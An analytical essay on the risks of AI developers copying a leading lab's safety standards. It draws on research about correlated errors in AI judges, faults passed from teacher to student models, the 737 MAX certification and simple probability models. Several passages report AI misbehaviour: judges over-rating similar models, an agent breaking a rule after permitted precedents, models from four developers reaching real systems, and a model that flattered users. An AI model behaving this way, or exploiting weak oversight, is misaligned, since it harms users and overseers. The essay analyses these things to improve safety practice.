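chance-adjusted agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose Alder's and Birch's models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be expected to be right on 81 questions (0.9 × 0.9) and wrong on one (0.1 × 0.1), so their results would match on 82. Suppose both are actually right on 87 and wrong on 7, so they match on 94. The adjusted agreement is then (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. A score of 0 would mean they matched no more often than expected by chance, and 1 would mean they always matched.

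In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for how confident each model is. They then had nine models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions, without showing the judges the correct answers.

All nine judge models gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because models similar to a good judge are often good themselves. The correlation weakened but remained when Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a large Meta model 67 percent, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Meta model 51 percent on a multiple-choice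 version of the questions.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. The mistakes of more capable models were more alike. If this continues, AI judges will become less useful as people find it harder to check answers themselves.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* with a simpler measure. They calculated how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 questions, pairs agreed in an average of 60 percent of those cases, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, tested on 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

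Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. Some of this overlap may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer rather than from copying.

An invented example shows how shared mistakes mislead a judge. Birch's model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. Alder's model, the judge, would give the same wrong answer as Birch's model on 12 of the other 30, so it marks those 12 as correct. It also wrongly rejects 5 of Birch's correct answers, so Birch's model scores 77 (70 − 5 + 12). If Birch trains on these verdicts, it rewards its model for 12 mistakes. Every developer that uses the same judge will tend to reward the same mistakes. This is a common-cause failure, and no test that uses that judge will reveal it.

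Using judges from several companies helps less than it seems to, for the same reason. In a third experiment, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate job applicants. In a simulated market of 20 firms, each firm used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 percent (0.75^20) expected if the firms had chosen independently. Some of the 20 percent may have been unsuitable.

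Both studies found correlations, and Goel and colleagues say they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher marks. Their exam questions also had definite answers. Whether an answer is too cautious is partly a matter of opinion, so researchers can't count shared mistakes about caution in the same way. Both studies date from early or mid-2025, so they didn't include today's strongest models.

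### What is known about commercial models

These experiments used fairly small models, and in many of the experiments researchers had planted the trait on purpose. The evidence about commercial models mostly concerns whether one company copied another, and there is less evidence about what the copying company's model inherited.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and other records that outsiders can't check, and it used the episode to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it had long supported.

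If the account is accurate, DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade answers against set criteria for use in reinforcement learning. It also asked Claude for harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, DeepSeek used Anthropic's model to teach values that Anthropic rejects. A follower that chooses its questions carefully can copy a leader's skill while replacing some of its values.

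MiniMax apparently copied from more than one version of Claude. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so any change in Claude's values between the two versions could have entered MiniMax's training data the next day.

Anthropic's main worry was that the copies were "unlikely to retain" Claude's safeguards. This fits the experiments in which refusals transferred poorly. But Anthropic didn't publish a comparison of how Claude and the three companies' models respond to harmful requests, so its warning remains a prediction.

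The closest thing to a documented inherited fault comes from a laboratory test with Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5, a model that anyone can download. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) studies AI agents that break a rule after a series of similar but permitted actions, as Nemotron does. Student models that learned from Nemotron's actions often broke the rule too, while students of a teacher without the fault kept to it. The test is more realistic than most because nobody had planted the fault in Nemotron, but the students were the researchers' own models, not another company's product.

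Kim and colleagues found that two commercial models, one from Google and one from the American company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time when both were wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the models. Independent development is very unlikely to produce so close a match, but the models may have had a common origin, or the leaderboard's records may contain a mistake. If the models had a common origin, customers who used one to check the other got almost no protection from its errors.

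### What a small developer gains

Birch may do worse by writing its own principles than by borrowing Anthropic's. A team of ten probably can't write them as carefully as a company that has spent years watching how its models respond to millions of users. Rules that Birch wrote in a week would be independent of Anthropic's, but would probably miss problems that Anthropic has already found.

A teacher model can pass on good behaviour. In the Nemotron experiment, the sound teacher's students followed the rule in every test. A student can also improve on its teacher. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but the student learned the teacher's caution about dangerous requests without learning to refuse harmless ones. The researchers designed the training to achieve this, so a follower that only collects a leader's answers shouldn't expect the same result.

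Differences between models can also make training more effective. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, and average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 percent. The stronger models gained most on tasks where their mistakes differed from those of the weaker models. This gives Birch a reason to learn from a model unlike its own, and hidden traits are also less likely to pass between such models.

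Accuracy can also matter more than independence. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, firms made the best hires when each used one of the latest models, even though these models shared more mistakes than models chosen at random. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. Birch may likewise do better with a strong borrowed judge than with a weak one of its own, even if its rivals use the same judge.

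Birch can test this before it commits. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of model and judge against answers known to be correct. Birch could have experts grade a few hundred of its model's answers and look for cases where Alder's model disagrees with them. The sample should include ordinary decisions that could put people at risk, as well as requests the model ought to refuse. Dong and colleagues advise testing at the scale of the real training run, so Birch would need to repeat the check on the finished model.

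## Aviation and medicines regulators that rely on a lead authority

Government regulators relied on one another's safety decisions long before AI developers began copying safety frameworks. In 2018 and 2019, aviation regulators faced the consequences of relying on an authority that was wrong.

### How one approval spreads

Before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft, a regulator must certify that its design meets the safety rules. The regulator in the manufacturer's country does most of this work. For Boeing, that is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Other regulators then validate the result, checking some parts themselves and accepting the rest.

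Repeating all the work would be slow and expensive. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in June 2012 and received it in March 2017. The FAA also had a good record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, credits the FAA's process with a major part in aviation's safety record. Over five years, one fatal airliner crash had occurred worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

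The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated the Boeing 737 MAX under an EU-US agreement. According to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021), EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said the agreement had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in projects the FAA had approved.

According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), when the agency first reviewed the aircraft, it concentrated on the main new features that others had pointed out to it, such as the engines and cockpit displays, and on differences between European and American rules. This is a sensible way to use a small team, as long as others point out the right features.

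### The system that EASA barely knew about

Nobody had adequately told EASA that software called MCAS was new or critical. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down when it pointed too steeply into the oncoming air. FAA (2021) lists among its faults that it relied on a single sensor for the angle and could repeat its command. One broken sensor could therefore cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

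The FAA didn't know enough about MCAS either. Boeing first designed the function for high-speed manoeuvres and later extended it to low speeds, but didn't update some of the certification documents. The description of MCAS was also dropped from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board that assessed pilots' training needs wasn't fully aware of the function.

The FAA had also delegated much of the work to Boeing, whose employees can approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. Most aviation authorities do this. For the MAX, the FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40 percent of the certification plans, and later delegated more. It kept the safety documents for MCAS at first, then delegated those too. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure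 on Boeing's staff and believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

EASA relied on the FAA, and the FAA relied on Boeing's employees. Boeing reused parts of its safety analysis for the previous generation of the 737. That analysis included assumptions about how pilots would respond to a faulty sensor, but MCAS had changed the effects a faulty sensor could have. An AI developer takes a similar risk when it judges a new model by comparing it with one that somebody has already tested.

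The rules were also part of the problem. They let Boeing certify some parts of the MAX to standards from 1967 because the aircraft was officially a new version of an old one. The reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, but that it dealt poorly with how many small changes interact. Peter DeFazio, who chaired a congressional committee that investigated the crashes, said the aircraft "was compliant and not safe", as Good Morning America reported. A foreign regulator could have confirmed that the FAA had followed the process and still missed the danger.

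### Two crashes and a copied repair

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing another 157. In both crashes, MCAS pushed the nose down after a sensor gave false readings.

Within nine days of the first crash, the FAA had ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots on what to do if the stabiliser moved by itself, but it let the aircraft keep flying with the same software. EASA endorsed the order and published it the same day.

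EASA thus copied the FAA's correction as well as its original mistake. According to the preliminary report on the Ethiopian crash, the pilots carried out the checklist for a runaway stabiliser and switched off its motor, but then couldn't move the stabiliser by hand. A follower that adopts all of the leader's corrections will get them quickly, but some will be inadequate.

### Who grounded the aircraft first

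After the second crash, several regulators stopped waiting for the FAA. EASA gives the dates.

| Date in March 2019 | Authority | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | United States | Told other countries it was reviewing planned changes to MCAS, but didn't ground the aircraft |
| 11 | China | Ordered its airlines to stop flying the 737-8 MAX |
| 12 | European Union | Suspended all MAX flights, including those by foreign airlines |
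| 13 | Canada | Banned the MAX from its airspace |
| 13 | United States | Grounded the MAX |

China and the EU had accepted the FAA's mistake when they approved the aircraft, but they had kept the legal power to withdraw that approval. They could act before the FAA did, and without proving exactly what was wrong. EASA based its decision on evidence that the two crashed flights had similar causes. Seeing that two new aircraft have crashed in the same way takes much less knowledge than finding the fault in advance.

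But a follower with this power still has to decide to use it. The foreign regulators didn't know that MCAS was dangerous, so the power didn't prevent the first crash, and they left the aircraft flying for more than four months afterwards. When they finally acted, China was two days ahead of the United States and the EU was one day ahead. Canada had the same power, but its transport minister said on 12 March that he would still fly on the aircraft, and he banned it only the next day.

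The early groundings may also have influenced the FAA, which reversed its position within two days while pressure grew at home and abroad.

### What EASA checked for itself

EASA then did much of the work it had previously left to others. About 20 of its experts spent around 20 months on the aircraft, according to EASA (2020). If they worked on nothing else, that is about 33 years of one person's time, which helps explain why regulators don't examine every foreign aircraft this thoroughly.

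The agency reviewed MCAS and the rest of the flight control system. Its pilots flew the aircraft and a simulator, and its engineers audited both Boeing and the company that supplied the flight control computer. They found several problems beyond MCAS:

- Damage to a single bundle of wires could make the stabiliser move by itself. Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft could return.
- The procedure for unreliable airspeed readings gave pilots too much to do at once, so it had to change.
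- Boeing had assumed that pilots would notice certain autopilot problems within half a second. EASA doubled this to one second when it set the minimum height for using the autopilot.
- Tests of sensor failures didn't fully support a type of flight that requires very precise navigation, so EASA prohibited it.

In some simulated failures, EASA's pilots also got results that differed from Boeing's documents, though EASA found none of these cases unsafe. EASA concluded that the weaknesses in Boeing's methods went beyond MCAS. The wiring problem is the best argument for an independent review, because a regulator that had checked only the software update could have missed it.

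Mining Weekly's *Boeing 737 MAX cleared to return to service by European aviation regulators* reports that the United States, Brazil and Canada cleared the MAX first. EASA followed on 27 January 2021. Ky said EASA had done all this testing itself, AIN reported. The one exception was a failure case for which EASA relied partly on other authorities' tests, because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator. It planned to finish that work after the aircraft returned to service.

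### Reliance and recognition in medicines

Medicines regulators have written guidance on how one authority should rely on another. A small country can't repeat every trial review and factory inspection that a large one has done. The World Health Organization's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) supports using other regulators' work as a general principle. It recommends that each country concentrate on what others can't do for it, such as watching for side effects and overseeing local factories and distributors.

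Under the definition quoted by Sillo (2024), a regulator practises reliance when it gives "significant weight" to another's assessment but still makes its own decision. Recognition goes further, because the regulator accepts another's decision under a legal arrangement without any further assessment, as WHO's *Covid-19 vaccines* (2021) explains. The arrangement can be mutual or one-way.

Suppose a company applies to sell a malaria tablet that a larger country has already approved. A regulator that recognises the larger country's decisions can accept the approval as it stands. One that practises reliance reads the foreign assessment, confirms that it covers the same tablet, considers whether the conclusion holds for its own patients, and may still reject the application.

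EASA's validation of the MAX was closer to reliance, since it examined part of the design. But EASA accepted MCAS without examining it properly, so for that system the outcome was much the same as recognition. AI developers can easily make the same mistake. Birch might study Alder's safety framework for a month and still copy one threshold without asking where the number came from.

Under WHO's guidance, a regulator that relies on another "remains independent, responsible and accountable" for its decisions. If the malaria tablet harms people, the regulator can't use the foreign approval as an excuse. This gives it a reason to read the assessment carefully and to withdraw its own approval if the evidence changes.

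### Checking that the product and its use are the same

A foreign assessment is useful only if it covers the same product. Singapore, for example, offers a shorter review for medical devices that certain foreign regulators have approved, but the intended use must be identical to the approved one (WHO, 2021). A heart monitor approved for use in hospitals wouldn't qualify if the company wanted to sell it for home use.

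Circumstances matter too, even when the product is identical. A vaccine that has to stay frozen may work well in Switzerland and be useless where the electricity often fails. A drug with serious side effects may be worth taking where a disease is common but not where it is rare. Likewise, an AI filter that suits one developer may not suit another that copies it but has different customers. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer must make a comparison of this kind before it can call its model similarly safe.

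Regulators need information to make these checks. WHO (2018) describes a procedure in which the original regulator can, with consent, share information with the regulators that rely on it. Those regulators must keep the information confidential. Some regulators also publish their assessments.

A regulator can change which authority it relies on. *Best practices for unilateral reliance for initial marketing authorization* (2025), from the drug industry's international association, IFPMA, suggests letting regulators use different reference authorities over a product's life. It also repeats WHO's advice that regulators publish a list of the authorities they accept. Drug companies benefit from faster approvals, so IFPMA has an interest in making reliance easier. Still, a regulator that consults several authorities is less exposed to the mistakes of any one of them.

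WHO's guidance is still current. IMDRF (2026), a document from an international forum of medical device regulators, cites it in support of relying on trusted partners. But the guidance describes how regulators should rely on one another, and in practice a regulator with few staff may accept a foreign approval without doing all the checks.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Regulators don't compete for customers, so EASA loses no sales to the FAA when it grounds a Boeing aircraft. National interests can still matter, since the EU has its own aircraft manufacturer, Airbus. By contrast, an AI developer that withdraws a model may lose customers to the company whose safety practices it copied, which gives it a reason to keep the model available.

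An AI developer also judges its own product, which makes it more like the Boeing employees who approved parts of the MAX than like EASA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought delegation could be safe with enough oversight, but an AI developer usually has no equivalent of the FAA checking its work.

Regulators have legal ways to obtain evidence. EASA could audit Boeing and its supplier, whereas an AI developer that copies a rival usually sees only what the rival publishes. EASA missed the danger of MCAS even though it had much better access, so an AI developer should expect to miss more problems.

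Aviation's standards are also older and better tested. Decades of flights and accident investigations have shown which rules work, while many AI thresholds still have little justification. But old standards can become outdated. Guidance that gives pilots three seconds to react to a failure dates back to at least the 1960s, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and the reviewers doubted that it still suited modern cockpits. AI models change much faster than cockpits, so an AI threshold could become outdated within a year or two.

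After the crashes, the FAA also let the authorities that had relied on it examine its work. Experts from the EU, China, Indonesia and six other countries joined a review that lasted about five months and included two weeks with Boeing's certification records. Companies that copy an AI developer's safety framework normally can't inspect the tests and decisions behind it, even after an accident.

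## When following is safer than setting one's own standard

Foreign regulators could ground the 737 MAX without waiting for the FAA. AI developers that copy a frontier lab's safety practices have at least as much freedom to depart from them, as the table of all eight cases shows.

| Case | What followers copied | Fixed or moving | What they inherited | Could they check it? | Could they depart from it? | What happened |
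|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | The outline of Anthropic's policy and perhaps some thresholds | Mostly fixed | Thresholds with little justification | Partly; the tests behind them were private | Yes | Twelve companies had a framework by March 2025, most with little detail |
| Promise to pause | A promise to stop if safeguards aren't ready | Fixed | Perhaps nothing, since each follower had its own written promise | Yes; Anthropic explained its withdrawal | Yes | No known follower dropped its promise because Anthropic did |
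| Competitor clauses | A rival's level of safeguards | Moving | The rival's carelessness | Poorly, especially before a release | Yes; using the clause is optional | No public sign that OpenAI has used its clause |
| EU rule on similarly safe models | The verdict on another model | Fixed, but the reference model can lose its status | Any danger the first assessment missed | Yes; the code requires enough information | Yes | No publicly known ruling yet |
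| Embedded evaluators | The pledge of employee-like access | Fixed, but vague | METR's blind spots, where both companies rely on it | Not at first; Anthropic's terms came a month later | Yes, and OpenAI allowed less access | OpenAI matched the pledge but not the terms |
| Shared contractor | Irregular's test environment | Moving | An open internet connection | Yes, but nobody did in time | Yes | Models from four developers got into real systems |
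| Safety training | Principles, answers or verdicts from a leader's model | Fixed for a text, moving for a model that the leader updates | Hidden traits and shared mistakes | Yes for a text, only partly for hidden traits | Easily for a text, otherwise only with more training | Student models in experiments picked up their teachers' faults |
| Aviation regulators | The FAA's approval of the 737 MAX | Fixed, then updated with the FAA's corrections | The danger from MCAS | Yes, but EASA didn't examine MCAS properly | Yes, and China and the EU did | Two crashes killed 346 people before the groundings |

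Followers were free to depart from the standard in every case, so freedom alone doesn't explain the outcomes. The worst harm came where followers relied on somebody else for something they could have checked themselves, as with MCAS and Irregular's test environment.

Eight cases can't tell us how often copying fails. A simple model can at least make clear what the answer depends on.

### A model with invented numbers

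Suppose Birch can either copy Alder's safety standard or write its own. A standard fails if it lets Birch release a dangerous model without enough protection. Birch's own standard would fail 30 percent of the time. A copy of Alder's can fail in three ways:

- Alder missed the hazard (10 percent).
- The standard doesn't suit Birch's models or customers (10 percent).
- Alder later weakens the standard, and Birch's copy weakens with it (5 percent).

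If the three are independent, the chance that the copy fails is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 23 percent

Copying is therefore safer. But if the chance of a poor fit is 20 percent and the chance of weakening is 10 percent, the copy fails 35 percent of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). Birch should then write its own standard, even though Alder is as good at spotting hazards as before. If only the chance of a poor fit changes, copying stops being safer when that chance reaches about 18 percent.

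The assumption of independence matters little here. The copy would fail 25 percent of the time if the three problems never occurred together, and 10 percent of the time if they overlapped as much as possible, so copying is safer in the first example either way. The 30 percent failure rate for a developer's own standards matters much more, and no developer has published a measurement of that rate.

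### One developer's interest and everyone's

Now suppose five developers reason like Birch and all copy Alder. If Alder missed the hazard, which happens 10 percent of the time, all five fail at once. If each had written its own standard and their mistakes were independent, all five would fail only about 0.24 percent of the time (0.3^5).

The table assumes that the copies are moving ones and that a poor fit at one developer is independent of a poor fit at another.

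| | All five copy Alder | Five independent standards |
|---|---|---|
| A given developer fails | 23% | 30% |
| Average number of failures | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| At least one developer fails | 50% | 83% |
| All five fail | 10% from Alder's miss alone, 14.5% with later weakening | 0.24% |

Whether copying is bad for everyone depends on the danger. If a single unprotected model is enough to cause a catastrophe, for example by helping somebody make a pandemic virus, the chance that at least one developer fails matters most, and copying reduces it from 83 to 50 percent. If the world can cope with one failure as long as another developer notices the problem and warns the rest, the chance that all five fail matters more, and independent standards are much better.

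The 0.24 percent figure is probably far too low, though. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. Nogueira and colleagues found the same pattern in code from twelve AI models. Letting five programs vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

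Developers who write their own standards still read the same research and hire from the same universities, so they may make some of the same mistakes. If mistakes common to all five developers account for a fifth of each one's 30 percent chance of failure, all five fail together about 6 percent of the time. If shared mistakes account for a third, that rises to about 10 percent, and setting their own standards no longer makes a joint failure less likely than copying Alder would.

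The same problem arises when one company combines several safety techniques. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten techniques whose failures are perfectly correlated and concludes that using all ten gives no more protection than using one.

### Why sensible choices can add up badly

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found a conflict of this kind in a model of hiring. Two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the applicants or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

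Under fairly mild conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, even though both would do better on average if both kept their recruiters. One reason is that when both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the next name on the same list, with the same mistakes, instead of getting a fresh opinion from its own recruiter. The other reason is that a firm with a better ranking more often hires the best applicant before its competitor can.

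Only the first reason applies to safety standards, because a developer that uses a good threshold doesn't take it away from anyone else. That reason applies even when nothing unusual happens, so monoculture, in which everybody relies on the same source, can lower the quality of ordinary decisions as well as making everyone vulnerable to the same shock.

The loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) extends the model to any number of firms and sources of advice. It proves that the best possible result is at most twice as good as the result when each firm pursues its own interest, and it calls monoculture "not that bad". The proof assumes that, for any two applicants, the advice is more likely to rank the better one first. Without some such condition, the loss has no limit. A leader that has overlooked a whole type of danger could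 give advice that violates this condition. The model also adds up the value of good hires, but five simultaneous safety failures may do more than five times the damage of one.

### How a herd forms on little evidence

Developers can also end up with the same standard without a common supplier, through an informational cascade. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes this as a situation in which it makes sense for people to follow those before them regardless of their own information.

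Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, decide one after another whether to adopt a threshold. Each has a private test that gives the right answer 75 percent of the time. Each can see the earlier decisions but not the earlier test results. Alder's and Birch's tests both favour the threshold, so both adopt it. Cedar's test is against it, but Cedar reasons that two earlier decisions outweigh one test and adopts it too. A fourth developer learns nothing from Cedar's decision, since Cedar would have adopted the threshold whatever its own test showed. The same is true of each later adoption, so a thousand developers could adopt the threshold on the evidence of only two tests.

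With tests this accurate, the herd settles on the right choice only 81 percent of the time, barely better than one developer acting alone. But a cascade rests on so little evidence that new evidence can easily overturn it. If one new test result becomes public per thousand decisions, on average, the figure rises to 86 percent, and with ten it rises to 98 percent.

Twelve companies' adoption of safety frameworks is therefore much weaker evidence that frameworks work than twelve independent judgements would be. Cascades aren't the only explanation for the adoption, since the Seoul commitments also pushed companies towards the same structure. People who copy each other can also be too cautious. Some patients waiting for a transplant refuse good kidneys because earlier patients refused them, according to a later survey of the theory, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer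 and colleagues, 2021).

### How much more the leader must know

A leader that knows only slightly more than its followers can leave them worse off than one that knows slightly less. Suppose again that each developer's test is right about 75 percent of the time. If Alder's test is slightly better than the others, Birch and every developer after it ignore their own tests and copy Alder, so all of them are right about 75 percent of the time. If Alder's test is slightly worse, Birch relies on its own. Cedar can then draw on three separate tests, including its own, and is right about 84 percent of the time.

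If Alder were right 95 percent of the time, the others should all follow it. For following to be safer, then, the leader needs a large advantage on the question at hand. Anthropic's long experience with users is a good reason to borrow its principles for ordinary conversations, but it had no comparable experience with the level 4 safeguards that it left blank. The FAA had an excellent safety record and still didn't know enough about MCAS. A follower should ask whether the leader has tested the particular practice the follower wants to copy.

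### Whether the leader publishes its reasons

Bikhchandani and colleagues compare followers who see only what others did with followers who also see the evidence. Those who see the evidence keep learning and eventually settle on the right choice, while those who see only others' actions stop learning once a cascade begins and often settle on the wrong one.

A threshold in a safety framework shows followers what the leader decided, but the evidence is in the test results and the argument behind it. Anthropic explained in February 2026 that its quick biology tests could no longer show that its models were safe, and any company using similar tests could act on that information. When xAI dropped its capability thresholds in 2025, followers could see the change but had no way to judge whether it was a correction.

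In the 1992 model, weak public evidence released before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off, because it can start a cascade by itself. An example in the paper is the fad set off by early reports about the health benefits of oat bran. Once a cascade has begun, new public evidence helps everyone who has yet to decide, at least if their private information is equally good. With a dozen frameworks already published, leaders probably do more good than harm by releasing even preliminary results.

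### Copying a hosted model's safeguards for open weights

Suppose Birch publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, while Alder lets customers use its model only on Alder's servers. Alder's safeguards may work well for Alder but be nearly useless to Birch. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why.

| Alder's safeguard | What happens if Birch copies it |
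|---|---|
| A filter on requests and answers | Users who run the model themselves can switch it off |
| Identity checks | Anybody can download the weights |
| Monitoring for misuse | Birch can't see what most users do |
| Training the model to refuse | The training stays in the weights, but users can remove it by training the model further |
| Withdrawing a faulty version | Existing copies keep working |

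In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version because outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it has published that model's weights. Users were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

The expected-harm model of Anterola and colleagues multiplies the harm an AI model adds by a figure for its exposure. A service open to the public counts as 1, a more restricted service counts as less, and open weights can count as more. Suppose, with invented figures, that Alder's restricted service counts as 0.1 and Birch's open weights as 2. The same ability would then do twenty times as much harm if Birch released it, so a threshold that is safe for Alder could be far too high for Birch.

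Birch may need a suitable threshold soon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks.

In November 2026, the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI) published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a good example of how to adapt somebody else's standard. Tse, Galeev and colleagues started from a general framework that Concordia AI had written with Shanghai AI Lab and went through it stage by stage, looking for every measure that works only while the developer controls access. For medium-risk models, the general framework relied on identity checks, limits on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where people use it, and publishing the weights removes all of these.

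Tse and colleagues therefore recommend lower capability thresholds for open-weight models. Developers should also test what a well-funded attacker could get out of the model after retraining it, because the model may look harmless as released. They should repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, training methods or the way they release the model.

The framework doesn't specify how much lower the thresholds should be, leaving this to an overall judgement. Some of its replacement safeguards are also uncertain. It recommends removing dangerous material from the training data, since users can't easily add knowledge that a model never had. Casper and colleagues report that one filtering method needed less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, though it removed many harmless documents. Another attempt at filtering, on gpt-oss, didn't work. Even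 when filtering works, users can still give the model dangerous documents to work with.

Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, then more people got access through Z.AI's own service, and Z.AI published the weights only after it had finished its safety tests. This gave the company time to find safety practices that fit poorly before it published the weights, which it could not recall.

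Sometimes a poor fit only becomes obvious in use. The 1992 paper on cascades describes a village in New Mexico where growers began planting a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. Within two years 60 percent had adopted it, but two years later only 3 percent still used it because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. Unlike the growers, who could go back to their old seed, a developer can't take back weights it has published.

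### Fixed versions, outside checks and room to be stricter

A fixed copy protects Birch if Alder later weakens its standard. It lowers the chance of failure from 23 to 19 percent in the model's first example and from 35 to 28 percent in the second, where copying becomes slightly safer than Birch's own standard again. But the copy can become outdated. In the second example, an extra 3 percent chance of failure from being outdated would cancel the advantage.

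Birch therefore shouldn't freeze its copy forever. It should make sure that the copy changes only when somebody at Birch decides that it should.

An outside check is most valuable when different followers use different checkers. Suppose a checker catches half of the hazards that Alder missed. If all five followers hire the same checker, a hazard gets past Alder and all of them 5 percent of the time. If they hire five checkers whose mistakes are independent, this falls to about 0.3 percent (0.1 × 0.5^5). That is nearly as good as five independent standards, and each follower keeps the benefit of Alder's knowledge. Real checkers' mistakes overlap more than this, so the improvement would be smaller in practice.

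A check is of little use if the follower can't act on it, so the follower also needs to be free to go beyond the leader's standard. G42 did this with audits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave it 90 percent for external review and Anthropic 75 percent. Both had committed to roughly annual outside reviews, but Anthropic's were to cover only whether it had followed its own procedures. Going beyond the leader also makes developers' practices more varied without weakening anyone's protection, whereas competitor clauses let a developer drop below the standard.

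### A middle course

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for the whole industry, with a shared way of measuring it, and would let any company set stricter thresholds for itself. A single follower can do something similar without waiting for the industry to agree:

1. Before reading the leader's standard, staff write down what they would have chosen and why. This preserves their own judgement, which a cascade would otherwise hide.
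2. The company adopts the leader's standard as a minimum and records its version and date.
3. Somebody independent checks whether it suits the company's own models and users.
4. The company reviews every change the leader makes. It adopts stricter rules at once and tests them afterwards. It adopts looser rules only if there is new evidence about the danger itself.

The earlier filter, which misses one dangerous request in a hundred, lets through about one a year at Alder but about a thousand at Birch. This time Birch adopts that miss rate only as its minimum standard, and it finds the difference in its local check before release. It decides to check customers' identities, which cuts dangerous requests from 100,000 to 1,000 a year, and to improve its filter to miss one in 500, so about two a year get through.

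A year later, Alder accepts a weaker filter because a rival has done so. Birch keeps its existing filter, because Alder's reason has nothing to do with how dangerous the requests are. When Alder finds that its filter misses requests in certain languages and fixes the problem, Birch copies the fix the same day and tests it the following week.

Under this rule, a follower would have kept its promise to pause when Anthropic changed its own policy in February 2026, because Anthropic's reasons included evidence that its tests were ambiguous but not evidence that the danger had fallen. Anthropic's April change to its threshold for automated AI research is harder to classify, because the new definition could be stricter for one model and looser for another. The cautious solution is to keep both definitions and act as soon as a model meets either. In 2018, EASA immediately adopted the FAA's instructions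 to pilots. The rule would have required this too, but EASA would then have had to test whether pilots could carry them out.

In the model, if Birch's check catches half of Alder's misses and half of the cases of poor fit, and its reviews stop four out of five weakenings, the chance of failure falls to about 11 percent in the first example (1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99) and about 16 percent in the second.

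An outside check would also improve a standard that Birch wrote itself. If the check caught half of the failures there too, Birch's own standard would fail 15 percent of the time. A checked copy is then clearly better than a checked original in the first example, but slightly worse in the second, where the leader's situation is very different from Birch's.

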